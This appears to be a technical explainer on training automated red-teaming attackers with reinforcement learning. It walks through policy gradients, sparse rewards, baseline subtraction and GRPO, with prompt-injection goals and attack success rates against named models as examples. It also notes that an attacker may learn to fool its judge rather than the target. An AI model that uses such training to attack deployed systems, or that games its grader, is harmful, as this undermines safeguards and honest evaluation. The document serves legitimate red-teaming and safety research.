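# Reward baselines and rare successes in reinforcement learning for automated red-teaming

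## How reinforcement learning is used to generate test attacks

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. For language models, this involves writing inputs that bring out behaviour the developer has tried to train away, such as giving an unsafe answer or obeying an instruction hidden in a web page that the model was only meant to read. People do much of this work by hand. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company built its own attacking model because human exercises take a long time to design and run, and they yield too few examples to train on.

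In automated red-teaming, a second language model writes the inputs. A developer can prompt a model to do this, but models without training for the task are poor at it. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) prompted a model to attack GPT-4 Turbo. About one attempt in fifty succeeded on one task and one in a hundred on another. Reinforcement learning improves such a model by trial and error. The model writes an input and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring inputs more likely.

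### One training step

The attacker is the model being trained. It is tested against a target model, whose weights normally stay fixed. A goal is an instruction that specifies which failure the attacker should elicit. A judge, which may be a short program or another language model, scores the target's response. An attempt consists of one test input, the target's response, and the resulting reward.

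Some of the goals that Beutel and colleagues used are harmless. Suppose the goal is to get the target to urge daily exercise on a user who asked about something else. The training program puts this goal into the attacker's prompt, and the attacker samples a test input one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probabilities it samples from are its policy. The program then places the input where the target will read it, such as in a web page the target has fetched for the user, and the target responds. The judge receives the response and a yes-or-no question about whether it urges daily exercise, and the probability the judge assigns to "yes" is the reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the attacker's parameters, usually after a batch of such attempts, and the next step begins.

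The loop is much the same elsewhere, and the judge varies most. In *Active Attacks* (2025), the judge is a toxicity classifier that returns a single number, which the attacker uses to update its policy. In *PISmith* (2026), Yin, Geng and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the target carried out the planted task and 0 if it did not. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA have a large model write a scoring rubric for each goal, because existing safety classifiers do not cover many of the failures they care about.

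### The policy gradient

Ordinary neural-network training computes how a score changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to raise the score. This requires a gradient through every step from the parameters to the score, and several steps in automated red-teaming don't provide one. The attacker's output is text, which is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be differentiated. The target is often available only through an interface that returns text, and the judge's verdict on a finished response isn't differentiable either. Having the target's weights solves only the access problem. OpenAI has full access to its own browser agent, yet its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists "non-continuous" objectives among the reasons for training the attacker by reinforcement learning. Beutel and colleagues note that methods that approximate a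 gradient through the text work well for eliciting a fixed, known output, but often find inputs unlike anything a person would write.

Policy-gradient methods differentiate neither the target nor the judge. Write π(x | g) for the probability that the attacker, with parameters θ, produces input x for goal g, and r for the reward. The quantity to raise is the expected reward, J(θ) = E[r]. Its gradient is

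∇J(θ) = E[ r · ∇ log π(x | g) ]

J is the sum, over all possible inputs, of each input's probability times its average reward, and θ affects only the probabilities. Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, the gradient of J is also an average over inputs the attacker writes, so a developer can estimate it by sampling. The factor ∇ log π(x | g) is the score vector, the direction in parameter space that makes the input x more likely. Computing it requires backpropagation only through the attacker. The probability of the target's response to a given input does not depend on θ, so it adds no term to the gradient.

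Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of updates REINFORCE and proved that, with one common learning rate, the average update is proportional to the true gradient. The rule makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward. The theorem applies only to the average, so any single update can point in almost any direction.

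With a pass-or-fail reward the formula simplifies. The expected reward is then just the success rate p, the probability that one attempt by the current attacker succeeds on the goal, and

∇p = p · (the mean score vector of successful attempts)

A failed attempt has reward r = 0 and contributes nothing to the gradient. If the success probability p is 0.01, about 99 in 100 attempts use a query to the target without changing the parameters. The factor p also shrinks the expected gradient, so a weak attacker's updates are smaller on average as well as less frequent.

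### Sparse reward

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, Murphy (2025) calls a reward sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions. In red-teaming, this means nearly every attempt receives a reward of zero. Writers often confuse sparsity with two other properties of a reward that cause much less trouble.

One difficulty is that the reward is delayed. An attacker writes many tokens and receives a single reward at the end, so no token has a reward of its own. Williams's episodic version of REINFORCE handles this case by multiplying the final reward by the sum of the score vectors over all the steps. Giving useful and useless tokens the same credit is wasteful, but an attacker that succeeds half the time can still learn this way. Rare success is a separate difficulty, since an immediate reward could be just as rare. OpenAI's post on Atlas describes "sparse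 and delayed success signals", and both words apply to attacks that unfold over tens or hundreds of the target's actions.

A pass-or-fail reward need not be sparse. If half of all attempts succeed (p = 0.5), the learner has plenty of successes and failures to compare. A graded reward, on the other hand, can be sparse. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) score attempts between 0 and 1, but they multiply several criteria together, so an input that triggers a refusal gets close to nothing. They treat this reward as sparse early in training. Padmakumar and colleagues use three levels: a low reward for output that contains no readable attack, slightly more for a well-formed attack that fails, and a high reward for success. This reward need not be sparse either. Against a robust target, though, an attacker that has mastered the format gets the same small reward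 on almost every attempt, so the learner again sees only two values, and the higher one is rare.

Rare successes are a greater problem in red-teaming than in most uses of reinforcement learning on language models. A developer who trains a model on mathematical problems can begin with the easy ones, so that some attempts succeed from the start. Yin and colleagues point out that an attacker's developer cannot adjust the difficulty in this way, because it depends largely on the strength of the target and its defences. When they trained an attacker with a standard method against a well-defended target of eight billion parameters, its mean reward stayed near zero. The developer can substitute a weaker target, but then the attacker trains against a different model from the one that needs testing.

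Better defences therefore make the attacker's training signal worse. OpenAI reports that one class of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, only 0.05% succeed against the newer model. An attacker that began training at that rate would see one success in about 2,000 attempts. The rate is low partly because GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a differently trained attacker might do better. But a developer who wants to test the next model still starts from a similar rate.

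*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) predicts the opposite, that more robust models will provide a better learning signal for stronger attackers. Both views can be right, depending on how often attacks succeed. While a fair share of attempts still succeed, the attacker learns more from a harder target because old tricks stop earning reward. When almost no attempts succeed, training has almost nothing to reinforce.

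### Generated rewards and multi-step training

Training can still work when the attacker's initial success rate is low. Beutel and colleagues began at 1% to 2% and ended far higher, with an attacker about the size of GPT-3.5. In the first of two steps, a language model generates a large and varied set of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting an existing collection of human red-teaming prompts. Each goal comes with its own yes-or-no criterion for the judge. These separate criteria matter most for prompt injection, where no general classifier could judge the responses because the same response may be right for one user's request and wrong for another's.

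The judge's probability of "yes" is a graded number, so two failed attempts can earn different rewards, and the attacker can learn from the difference before its first clear success. This may partly explain why the attacker began to improve from such a low initial success rate, although the paper does not isolate the effect. For unsafe answers, the reward was the average of this probability and a score from OpenAI's moderation classifier.

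The second idea addresses repetition, because an attacker that REINFORCE has pushed towards one successful input tends to keep writing it. During training, Beutel and colleagues had the attacker make five attempts in a row, with access to its earlier attempts and their results, and rewarded each new attempt for differing from the most similar earlier one. In one variant, they removed the part of the text's numerical representation that reflects the goal before measuring similarity, so that only differences in style or tactics counted. They multiplied the components of the reward, including a penalty for length and, on the first attempt, a term for staying close to an example. Multiplication stops the attacker from neglecting any one aim, but a single factor near zero brings the whole reward close to zero. Because such low rewards hurt training, they kept the length term between 0.5 and 1.

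| Attacker | Success, prompt injection | Success, unsafe answers | Diversity, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Moderation score as the success reward | not applicable | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Generated rewards, single step | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Generated rewards, multi-step | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Multi-step, novelty in style only | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

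The figures for the trained attackers are averages over three training runs, and a higher diversity score means more varied attempts. The attacker trained on the moderation score alone succeeds almost every time, but its attempts are nearly all the same. Generated rewards and multi-step training restore some of the lost variety, with a modest drop in success rate.

In the prompt-injection experiment, the generated criteria supplied both the training reward and the final grade, so the results cannot distinguish an attacker that learned to fool the judge from one that learned to fool the target. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In the other experiment, the attackers mostly did not pursue their assigned goals. When graded by the specific criterion instead of the moderation score, the single-step attacker succeeded on 15% of attempts and the multi-step ones on 3%. The attackers had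 learned mainly from the half of the reward that was easier to earn, as one would expect with a policy gradient. Results also varied widely between runs. A comparison method by Hong and colleagues (2024), which rewards novelty relative to earlier batches, averaged 0.69 on unsafe answers with an error bar of 0.42.

### From 2022 to 2026

This line of work goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which trained an attacker with an actor-critic method, in which a second learned component, the critic, predicts the reward. Multi-step training with generated rewards followed in 2024. From 2025 many researchers replaced the critic with group-relative methods, which compare an attempt with others made for the same goal. RL-Hammer, by Wen and colleagues, was an early example in prompt injection. By then developers were using trained attackers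 on their own products. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that one had helped to harden its Atlas browser agent. In July 2026 it reported that it had used attacks from GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6, and that GPT-Red had been trained with as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. Trained attackers still lose variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) rewarded an attacker for success alone while also updating the target. In all three runs, the spread of its attacks fell to 61–63% of the untrained attacker's while its success kept rising.

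Anyone who reads these papers side by side will meet the word "baseline" in two unrelated senses. The seven baselines of Yin and colleagues are rival ways of attacking, and the baseline of Padmakumar and colleagues is the model before training. In the older sense, which goes back at least to Williams, a baseline is a number b that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before it updates the parameters:

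change in θ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(x | g)

where α is the learning rate. The formulas above set b to zero. From here on "baseline" has only this second sense, and a rival method is a comparison method.

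## What subtracting a baseline does to a policy gradient

Suppose an attacker succeeds on one attempt in a hundred, and the baseline is its average reward, 0.01. Subtracting the baseline lowers the weight of a success in the update from 1 to 0.99 and the weight of a failure from 0 to −0.01, so the update now makes failed inputs slightly less likely. The average update stays exactly the same, even though failures now contribute to it. The baseline changes only how much the update varies from batch to batch, and it changes that very little when successes are rare.

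### Why the average update stays the same

Write s for the score vector ∇ log π(x | g), and call r − b the advantage. The average update from one attempt is

E[(r − b) · s] = E[r · s] − E[b · s]

The first term is the gradient of the expected reward. If b does not depend on the input that the attacker samples, it comes out of the second average and leaves b · E[s]. The score vector averages to zero:

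E[s] = Σ π(x | g) · ∇ log π(x | g) = Σ ∇π(x | g) = ∇ Σ π(x | g) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the inputs the attacker could write add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so a parameter change that makes some inputs more likely must make others less likely by the same total. Subtracting the same baseline b from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) allow the baseline to be random and to vary with the goal, provided that for a given goal it is independent of the attempt it applies to. A running average of past rewards meets this condition, and so does the mean reward of the other attempts at the same goal. The attempt's own reward does not, and using it as the baseline (b = r) makes every advantage zero, so the attacker never learns. A group mean that includes the attempt's own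 reward also violates the condition, but this only shrinks the average update by a known factor.

If the average stays the same, the only reason to subtract a baseline is to reduce noise. In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) treat baseline subtraction as a case of a general method for estimating an average from samples. The method subtracts a second quantity that has a known average and tends to fluctuate with the quantity being estimated. Here the second quantity is b · s, whose average is zero. When r · s and b · s rise and fall together, their difference fluctuates less than r · s alone.

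### The baseline with the least noise

The update is a vector, so its variance here means the sum of the variances of its components. For one attempt,

Var = E[(r − b)² · |s|²] − |∇J|²

The last term does not contain b. Minimising the variance thus means minimising the first term, the second moment. Its derivative with respect to b is zero when E[(r − b) · |s|²] = 0, which gives

b* = E[r · |s|²] / E[|s|²]

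Greensmith and colleagues derived this baseline and showed that any other constant b adds exactly E[|s|²] · (b − b*)² to the variance. The increase is small when b is close to b* and grows quadratically as b moves away in either direction.

The optimum b* is an average of the reward in which attempts with longer score vectors count for more, because s multiplies whatever the baseline fails to cancel. Its distance from the ordinary mean reward is

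b* − E[r] = Cov(r, |s|²) / E[|s|²]

so the two coincide only when the reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of the score vector. Writers often leave this condition out. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, gives the expected reward as the variance-minimising baseline without qualification. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, proved that the expected reward is optimal for a single sample if every action has a score vector of the same length. They expect that condition to be "hardly ever satisfied".

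### Pass-or-fail rewards

Assume for the moment that successes and failures have score vectors of the same average squared length, M. The best baseline is then the mean reward, which for a pass-or-fail reward is the success rate p. Successes have weight 1 − p and failures −p, so the second moment is

M · [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = M · p(1 − p)

Without a baseline, the second moment is M · p, where p is the success rate. The baseline removes a fraction p of it, which is 90% at p = 0.9, 50% at p = 0.5 and 1% at p = 0.01. GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeed 0.05% of the time, so the baseline removes only 0.05% there. At p = 0.01, a developer could get the same benefit as the baseline by running about 1% more attempts.

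Without a baseline, training an attacker that nearly always succeeds pushes up the probability of nearly everything it writes. Most of these updates eventually cancel out, but until then they add noise, which subtracting a baseline removes. When nearly every attempt fails, nearly every reward is already zero, so subtracting a baseline of 0.01 removes almost no noise.

These figures depend on the assumption about M. Suppose instead that the average squared length is k times as large for successes as for failures. Then

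b* = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and the best baseline removes a fraction b* of the second moment. At p = 0.01 that is 2% for k = 2 and 9% for k = 10. Removing half would take k = 99.

Such values of k are possible in the two-action learner that Greensmith and colleagues analyze. If one action always succeeds and the other always fails, their formula gives a best baseline of 1 − p. With p = 0.01, the best baseline is 0.99, far from the mean reward of 0.01. Because the successful action is rare, its score vector is 99 times as long as the other's and points the opposite way. A success then contributes a long vector with weight 0.01, and a failure contributes a short one with weight −0.99. Both products equal the true gradient, so the estimate has no noise. This works because, with two actions, making the wrong one less likely makes the right one more likely. An attacker chooses among a vast number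 of texts. When it makes one failed text less likely, the freed probability goes to all the others, and nearly all of those fail too.

Real language models lie somewhere between the two cases. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, measured the squared length of the score vector for different responses to one prompt and found that it varied widely. Each token adds its own part, which they approximate from the model's output probabilities as

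1 − 2π(token) + Σ π²

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A token the model chose with 99% confidence adds almost nothing, while one it picked from ten equally likely candidates adds 0.9. Long or surprising texts therefore have long score vectors. Han and Hu expect the best baseline to lie above the mean reward in most language-model training, because longer responses tend to earn more.

For an attacker, the sign of b* − p is less clear. An early success is probably an unusual text with a long score vector, which raises b* above p. Once the attacker has learned a trick and repeats it, its successes consist of tokens to which it assigns high probability, and b* may fall below p. A length penalty like that of Beutel and colleagues also weakens the link between text length and reward.

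Experiments have given mixed results on whether an optimal baseline is worth using. Keane and Gao trained agents on two simulated control tasks, 50 times each, with and without an optimal baseline on top of a standard learned one. On one task it made no meaningful difference, and on the other the standard version learned slightly faster. When they held the policy fixed, the learned mean-reward baseline gave less noise than the learned "optimal" one, presumably because the optimum is harder to estimate. Li and colleagues, by contrast, report that they matched the results of 32 responses per prompt with only 4 by using a separate optimal baseline for each token. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) also reports gains from a variance-optimal baseline on a four-billion-parameter model.

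Both positive results come from tasks with checkable answers, and neither group trained an attacker. Rare success also makes b* harder to estimate. With a pass-or-fail reward, only successful attempts contribute to the numerator of b*. A batch with no successes therefore gives an estimate of zero, and a batch with one success gives an estimate that depends heavily on the length of that attempt's score vector.

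### Signal and noise in a batch of attempts

Since a baseline can reduce the noise only slightly at low p, the number of attempts largely determines how noisy training is. The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the average update divided by the standard deviation around it. When this ratio is well below 1, a typical update is mostly noise.

Consider the average of N fresh attempts at one goal, with no baseline. Let m be the mean score vector of successful attempts and M₁ their average squared length. The signal is |∇p| = p · |m|. The second moment of one attempt is p · M₁, and averaging over N attempts divides the variance by N. Hence

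SNR = √(N·p) · |m| / √(M₁ − p·|m|²)

For small p, the subtracted term has little effect, so the ratio is about √(N·p) times |m|/√M₁, where N·p is the expected number of successes in the batch. The factor |m|/√M₁ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how similar the successes' score vectors are. It equals 1 when they are all identical and falls as they become more varied. If it were 0.1, a ratio of 1 would require about 100 successes, or 10,000 attempts at p = 0.01.

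If the score vectors of successful attempts agree equally closely, the number of attempts needed to reach a given signal-to-noise ratio is inversely proportional to the success rate. An attacker that succeeds 0.05% of the time therefore needs twenty times as many attempts as one that succeeds 1% of the time. Doubling the ratio at either rate takes four times as many attempts. If all score vectors are the same size, subtracting the mean reward as a baseline improves the ratio by half a percent at a 1% success rate.

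The same scaling appears in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), which models a task that succeeds only if all n independent steps succeed, each with probability q. The overall success rate is qⁿ, and the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the square root of that rate. If each of ten steps has a 50% chance of success, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the ratio per attempt is on the order of 1/32. This is relevant to attacks that unfold over many of the target's actions, although real steps are seldom independent.

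Some common stabilising measures do not help with this kind of noise. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that with k successes in a batch, the variance in the estimated mean score vector of successes scales as 1/k. Clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the policy, may shrink the update but cannot supply more successes. A developer can take smaller steps when the signal is weak, and Huang and colleagues derive a learning rate that follows the signal-to-noise ratio. Smaller steps average out the noise over more batches, which requires more attempts.

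### Different weights, same direction

Subtracting a baseline is one way to weight successes and failures differently. A developer might instead double the weight of each success, or penalise failures and ignore successes. Let successes have weight a and failures weight c. The average update is

a · p · E[s | success] + c · (1 − p) · E[s | failure]

The score vector averages to zero overall, so (1 − p) · E[s | failure] = −p · E[s | success]. Substituting gives

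average update = (a − c) · p · E[s | success] = (a − c) · ∇p

With a pass-or-fail reward, fresh samples and a single goal, every weighting with a greater than c gives an update that points in the same direction on average. Using the two weights is equivalent to using a baseline of −c/(a − c) and multiplying the learning rate by a − c. The choice of weights affects the step size and the noise. The table shows the noise for five weightings at p = 0.01, again with score vectors of equal size. Its last column shows how many attempts each weighting needs, relative to the mean-reward baseline, to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

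| Weight on success | Weight on failure | Equivalent baseline | Average update | Second moment | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ∇p | 0.0100 M | 1.01 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 | ∇p | 0.0099 M | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | ∇p | 0.25 M | 25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.33 | 3∇p | 1.03 M | 12 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | ∇p | 0.99 M | 100 |

At a 1% success rate, an attacker that learned only from its failures would get the same average gradient update as one that learned only from its successes, but it would need about a hundred times as many attempts to estimate that update as reliably. When successes are rare, a good baseline barely reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, but a bad one, such as a single constant for all goals, can increase it greatly. If half the goals succeed at 50% and half at 1%, the overall mean reward is 0.255, and using it as the baseline raises the second moment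 of the gradient estimate on the hard goals about sevenfold compared with no baseline.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, proved a more general version. They let the weight of an attempt depend on how many of the other attempts at the same goal succeeded, which covers most methods now in use. As long as a success always has more weight than a failure, the average update is still a positive multiple of ∇p, and it is the exact gradient of some increasing function of p. That function is p itself for plain REINFORCE, and close to log p for a method that averages its update over only the successes.

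The factor ∇p remains in the gradient under every weighting, and Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the policy gradient can help a model that never succeeds.

The result also applies to only one step at a time. Two weightings with the same average update produce different random steps, which can lead the attacker to explore different inputs over a long run.

### Graded rewards

All the weightings above agree because a reward with two values has only one gap to widen or narrow, whereas a reward with three values has two. Suppose the three-level reward of Padmakumar and colleagues gives 0 for unreadable output, 0.1 for well-formed failures and 1 for successes, and these occur 30%, 69% and 1% of the time. The expected reward is 0.079, of which 0.069 comes from well-formed failures, so much of the pressure on the attacker is to write readable attacks. If the developer changes the weights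 to 0, 0 and 1, all of the pressure is to succeed. Both weightings rank the outcomes sensibly, but their average updates can point in quite different directions.

Subtracting a baseline still leaves the average gradient unchanged when rewards are graded, because the proof doesn't depend on the number of reward levels. Problems arise when an algorithm stretches or compresses the rewards. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, note that the increasing function of p that explains such methods for pass-or-fail rewards has no counterpart for graded ones.

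The length of the score vector, by contrast, does not affect the direction result. If successes have longer score vectors than failures, this changes the noise figures in the table but not the average updates.

### Stale attempts and clipped ratios

The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged assumes that the attempts come from the attacker's current policy. In practice they often come from a slightly older one, because programs reuse one batch for several updates or generate new attempts while training continues. Han and Hu add that generation and training usually run on separate software, which can compute different probabilities from identical parameters. In either case, the current policy's score vector no longer averages to zero over the attempts, so the baseline shifts the average update.

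The standard correction multiplies each attempt by its importance ratio, the probability of the input under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. With this ratio the weighted score vector averages to zero again, so subtracting any baseline adds no bias. But the ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small changes compound. For a 200-token text, the ratio is 7.3 if each token has become 1% more likely and 0.13 if each has become 1% less likely. A few attempts can therefore dominate the batch, so developers usually clip or truncate the ratios, and the weighted score vector then generally no longer averages to zero.

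The table shows the effect for the attacker with two possible inputs, one that always succeeds and one that always fails, where v is the true gradient. The successful input had probability 0.01 when the attacker wrote the batch and now has probability 0.02, so its ratio is 2. The third column leaves the ratio out, and the fourth clips it at 1.2. The last column follows proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that drops an attempt from the update if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above the upper limit, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below the lower limit.

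| Baseline | Full ratio | No ratio | Ratio clipped at 1.2 | PPO's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v | 0.50 v | 0.60 v | 0 |
| 0.02 | v | 0.51 v | 0.61 v | 0.02 v |
| 1 | v | 1.01 v | 1.00 v | 1.00 v |

The baseline leaves the average update unchanged only when the full ratio is used. Under PPO's clipping rule, it also determines which attempts contribute to the update, because it sets the sign of the advantage. With a baseline of 0 or 0.02, the success has a positive advantage, and the rule drops it because its probability has already doubled. The rule is meant to stop a batch from changing the same input's probability too much, but when an attacker has one success in its batch, it can remove the only informative attempt. With the two inputs here, the baseline can change only the length of the update, but with many inputs it can also change the direction.

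Subtracting the baseline b adds −b times the average clipped score vector to the update. If b equals the success rate p, this term shrinks as successes become rarer, but the gradient also has a factor of p, so rarity does not remove the problem.

Han and Hu propose a different target for the estimate, the covariance between the reward and the clipped score vector. Without clipping, this covariance equals the ordinary policy gradient, because the score vector averages to zero. With clipping, it is no longer the true gradient, but it still doesn't change when a constant is added to every reward. One can estimate it by subtracting the sample mean from the rewards, as group-based baselines do, or by subtracting the expected value from the clipped score vectors, which they call score centering.

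If the program clips one ratio for the whole text, the group mean is enough, and score centering adds nothing. Many programs instead clip a separate ratio for each token. The expected clipped score then depends on the text so far and differs between attempts, so the group mean no longer cancels it. The covariance between the reward and those expected scores remains as a bias. Han and Hu recommend score centering in this case, which is feasible because the expectation for one token is a sum over the vocabulary. After centering, any constant baseline gives the right average, though the noise still depends on how close the baseline is to b*. Their paper contains no experiments, so it shows that the bias exists but not how large it is in a real training run.

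### Several goals at once

An attacker usually trains on many goals with one set of parameters. Its average update is then the sum over goals of (a − c) · ∇p, where each goal has its own weights a and c and success rate p. Subtracting a baseline leaves a − c equal to 1 for every goal, even if the baseline differs between goals, so it does not change their relative contributions. A method that also rescales the advantages separately for each goal does change those contributions, which can change the direction of the total update.

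Without rescaling, easy goals dominate the average update. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes REINFORCE as weighting each prompt by its success probability, p. If one goal has p = 0.5 and another has p = 0.01, and their successes have mean score vectors of similar length, the easy goal contributes 50 times as much to the update. Dividing each goal's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards, √(p(1 − p)), reduces this ratio to about 10 to 1, and dividing by p instead makes the contributions equal. Either division multiplies a goal's noise by the same factor as its signal, so the hard goal gains weight but its signal-to-noise ratio stays the same.

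Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these scalings to plain p. For a single goal, their gradients all point in the same direction, and a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under any of them. When there are several goals, Davis and Recht consider the practical effect of the scaling hard to predict.

Heckel and colleagues compared standard methods with weightings that favour hard problems, using mathematical tasks. On arithmetic puzzles, a three-billion-parameter model that began with 2.5% of answers correct reached about 80% with the new weightings and 74% with the standard ones. The two sets of runs were nearly level until they reached 74%, after which only the runs with the new weightings kept improving. The gain therefore came from hard problems left over late in training, and the new weightings did not shorten the early phase when correct answers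 were rare. On school mathematics problems, starting from 1.3% correct, one of the new weightings did slightly better than the standard method. Where models began with 30% to 40% of answers correct, the weighting made no notable difference.

The new weightings also penalise attempts at problems where every attempt failed, which the standard methods ignore. When Heckel and colleagues removed these penalties on the arithmetic puzzles, the results got worse but were still better than the standard method's, so the changed balance between problems probably accounts for part of the gain. On the school problems, the penalties initially dominated the update, so the researchers had to switch them off for the first 50 to 100 steps.

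## Baselines taken from a group of attempts

A developer who wants to subtract the mean reward first has to estimate it, and it differs from goal to goal. A moving average over all of training gives one number for all goals, which is too low for the easy ones and too high for the hard ones. A critic can predict a separate mean for each goal, but *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, points out that a critic is typically about as large as the model in training and requires much more memory and computation. A method that needs less of both is to have the attacker make a group of G attempts at the same goal in one training step and compare their rewards.

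### The mean of the other attempts

The leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) for attempt i is the mean reward of the other G − 1 attempts in its group:

bᵢ = (sum of rⱼ over all j ≠ i) / (G − 1)

The advantage is rᵢ − bᵢ. The attacker samples its attempts independently, so bᵢ does not depend on the input in attempt i, and subtracting it does not change the average update. *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) used this baseline to train a model that plans short routes through a set of cities. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) credited the idea to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende.

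Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied a baseline taken from a group of attempts to language models trained on human preferences, where it did better than PPO on every dataset and model they tried. They prefer it to a moving average because it is recomputed for each prompt at each step, though this requires more sampling. In red-teaming, every extra attempt also uses a query to the target. Each attempt contributes to the update, but making several attempts per goal means that a fixed number of attempts covers fewer goals.

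Estimating the baseline also adds noise. Han and Hu derive the variance of the leave-one-out update. If successes and failures have score vectors of the same average squared length, their formula gives about G/(G − 1) times the variance obtained with the true mean reward, where G is the number of attempts in the group. For a group of eight, that is 14% more. Using the true mean reward removes only a fraction p of the variance, where p is the success rate, so the leave-one-out baseline reduces variance only when p is above roughly 1/G. With eight attempts and a success rate of 1%, the update has about 13% more variance than with no baseline. A developer who uses the leave-one-out baseline for all goals accepts slightly more variance on hard goals in exchange for less on goals where the attacker succeeds more often.

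### The plain group mean

A simpler program subtracts the mean r̄ of all G rewards in the group from each reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline in an algorithm called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

The group mean includes the attempt's own reward, which shrinks the average update by a known factor. The factor follows from the group's total reward, which is the attempt's own reward plus that of the others:

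G · r̄ = rᵢ + (G − 1) · bᵢ

Subtracting both sides from G · rᵢ and dividing by G gives

rᵢ − r̄ = (G − 1)/G · (rᵢ − bᵢ)

When the baseline is the mean of the whole group, each advantage equals the leave-one-out advantage times a factor that depends only on group size. The factor is 7/8 for a group of eight and 1/2 for a group of two. A developer can cancel it by raising the learning rate, which makes the two methods' updates identical. The factor matters only when a program uses groups of different sizes, because goals with smaller groups then count for slightly less.

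### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ, where σ² = (sum of (rⱼ − r̄)² over the group) / G

If all the rewards in a group are equal, σ is zero, and programs set the advantages to zero. The attacker learns nothing from such a uniform group under any of the three formulas. In a mixed group, where the rewards differ, the formulas give different weights.

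If one of eight attempts at a goal succeeds, the group mean is 1/8, so the success has a plain advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. The standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.331, so dividing by it roughly triples every advantage.

| Method | Weight on the success | Weight on each failure |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | −0.143 |
| Plain group mean | 0.875 | −0.125 |
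| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 |

If k of the G attempts succeed, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k))/G. GRPO then gives each success an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure −√(k/(G − k)). If only one attempt succeeds, these become √(G − 1) and −1/√(G − 1). *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, and at that group size a single success would have an advantage of 7.9 and each failure −0.13. When half the attempts succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1 for any group size.

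Some implementations use G − 1 instead of G in the formula for σ². The advantages in the example are then 2.47 and −0.35. For a given group size, this change again scales the advantages by a constant factor.

### How much the division favours hard goals

A large advantage for a rare success does not by itself mean a large update, because the group contains only one such success. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the whole update from one mixed group with pass-or-fail rewards:

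GRPO: σ · (mean score vector of successes − mean score vector of failures)

plain group mean: σ² · (the same difference)

The GRPO and plain-mean updates point in the same direction. With eight attempts, an evenly split group has σ = 0.5 and a group with one success has σ = 0.331. If the difference in brackets has the same length in both groups, the group with one success produces an update 66% as large as the even split under GRPO, and 44% as large under the plain mean. So evenly split groups still produce the largest updates under GRPO, but by a smaller margin than under the plain mean.

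On average over many large groups, dividing by σ multiplies the gradient of the success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This multiplier is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 4.6 at 5% and 10 at 1%. The resulting gradient is that of 2·arcsin(√p), so GRPO with large groups maximises that function instead of p itself. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

Real groups are much smaller, which weakens the effect. The multipliers below come from an exact sum that Bay and Yearick give for groups of any size. The last column compares an easy goal with a hard one, assuming the mean score vectors of their successes have similar lengths.

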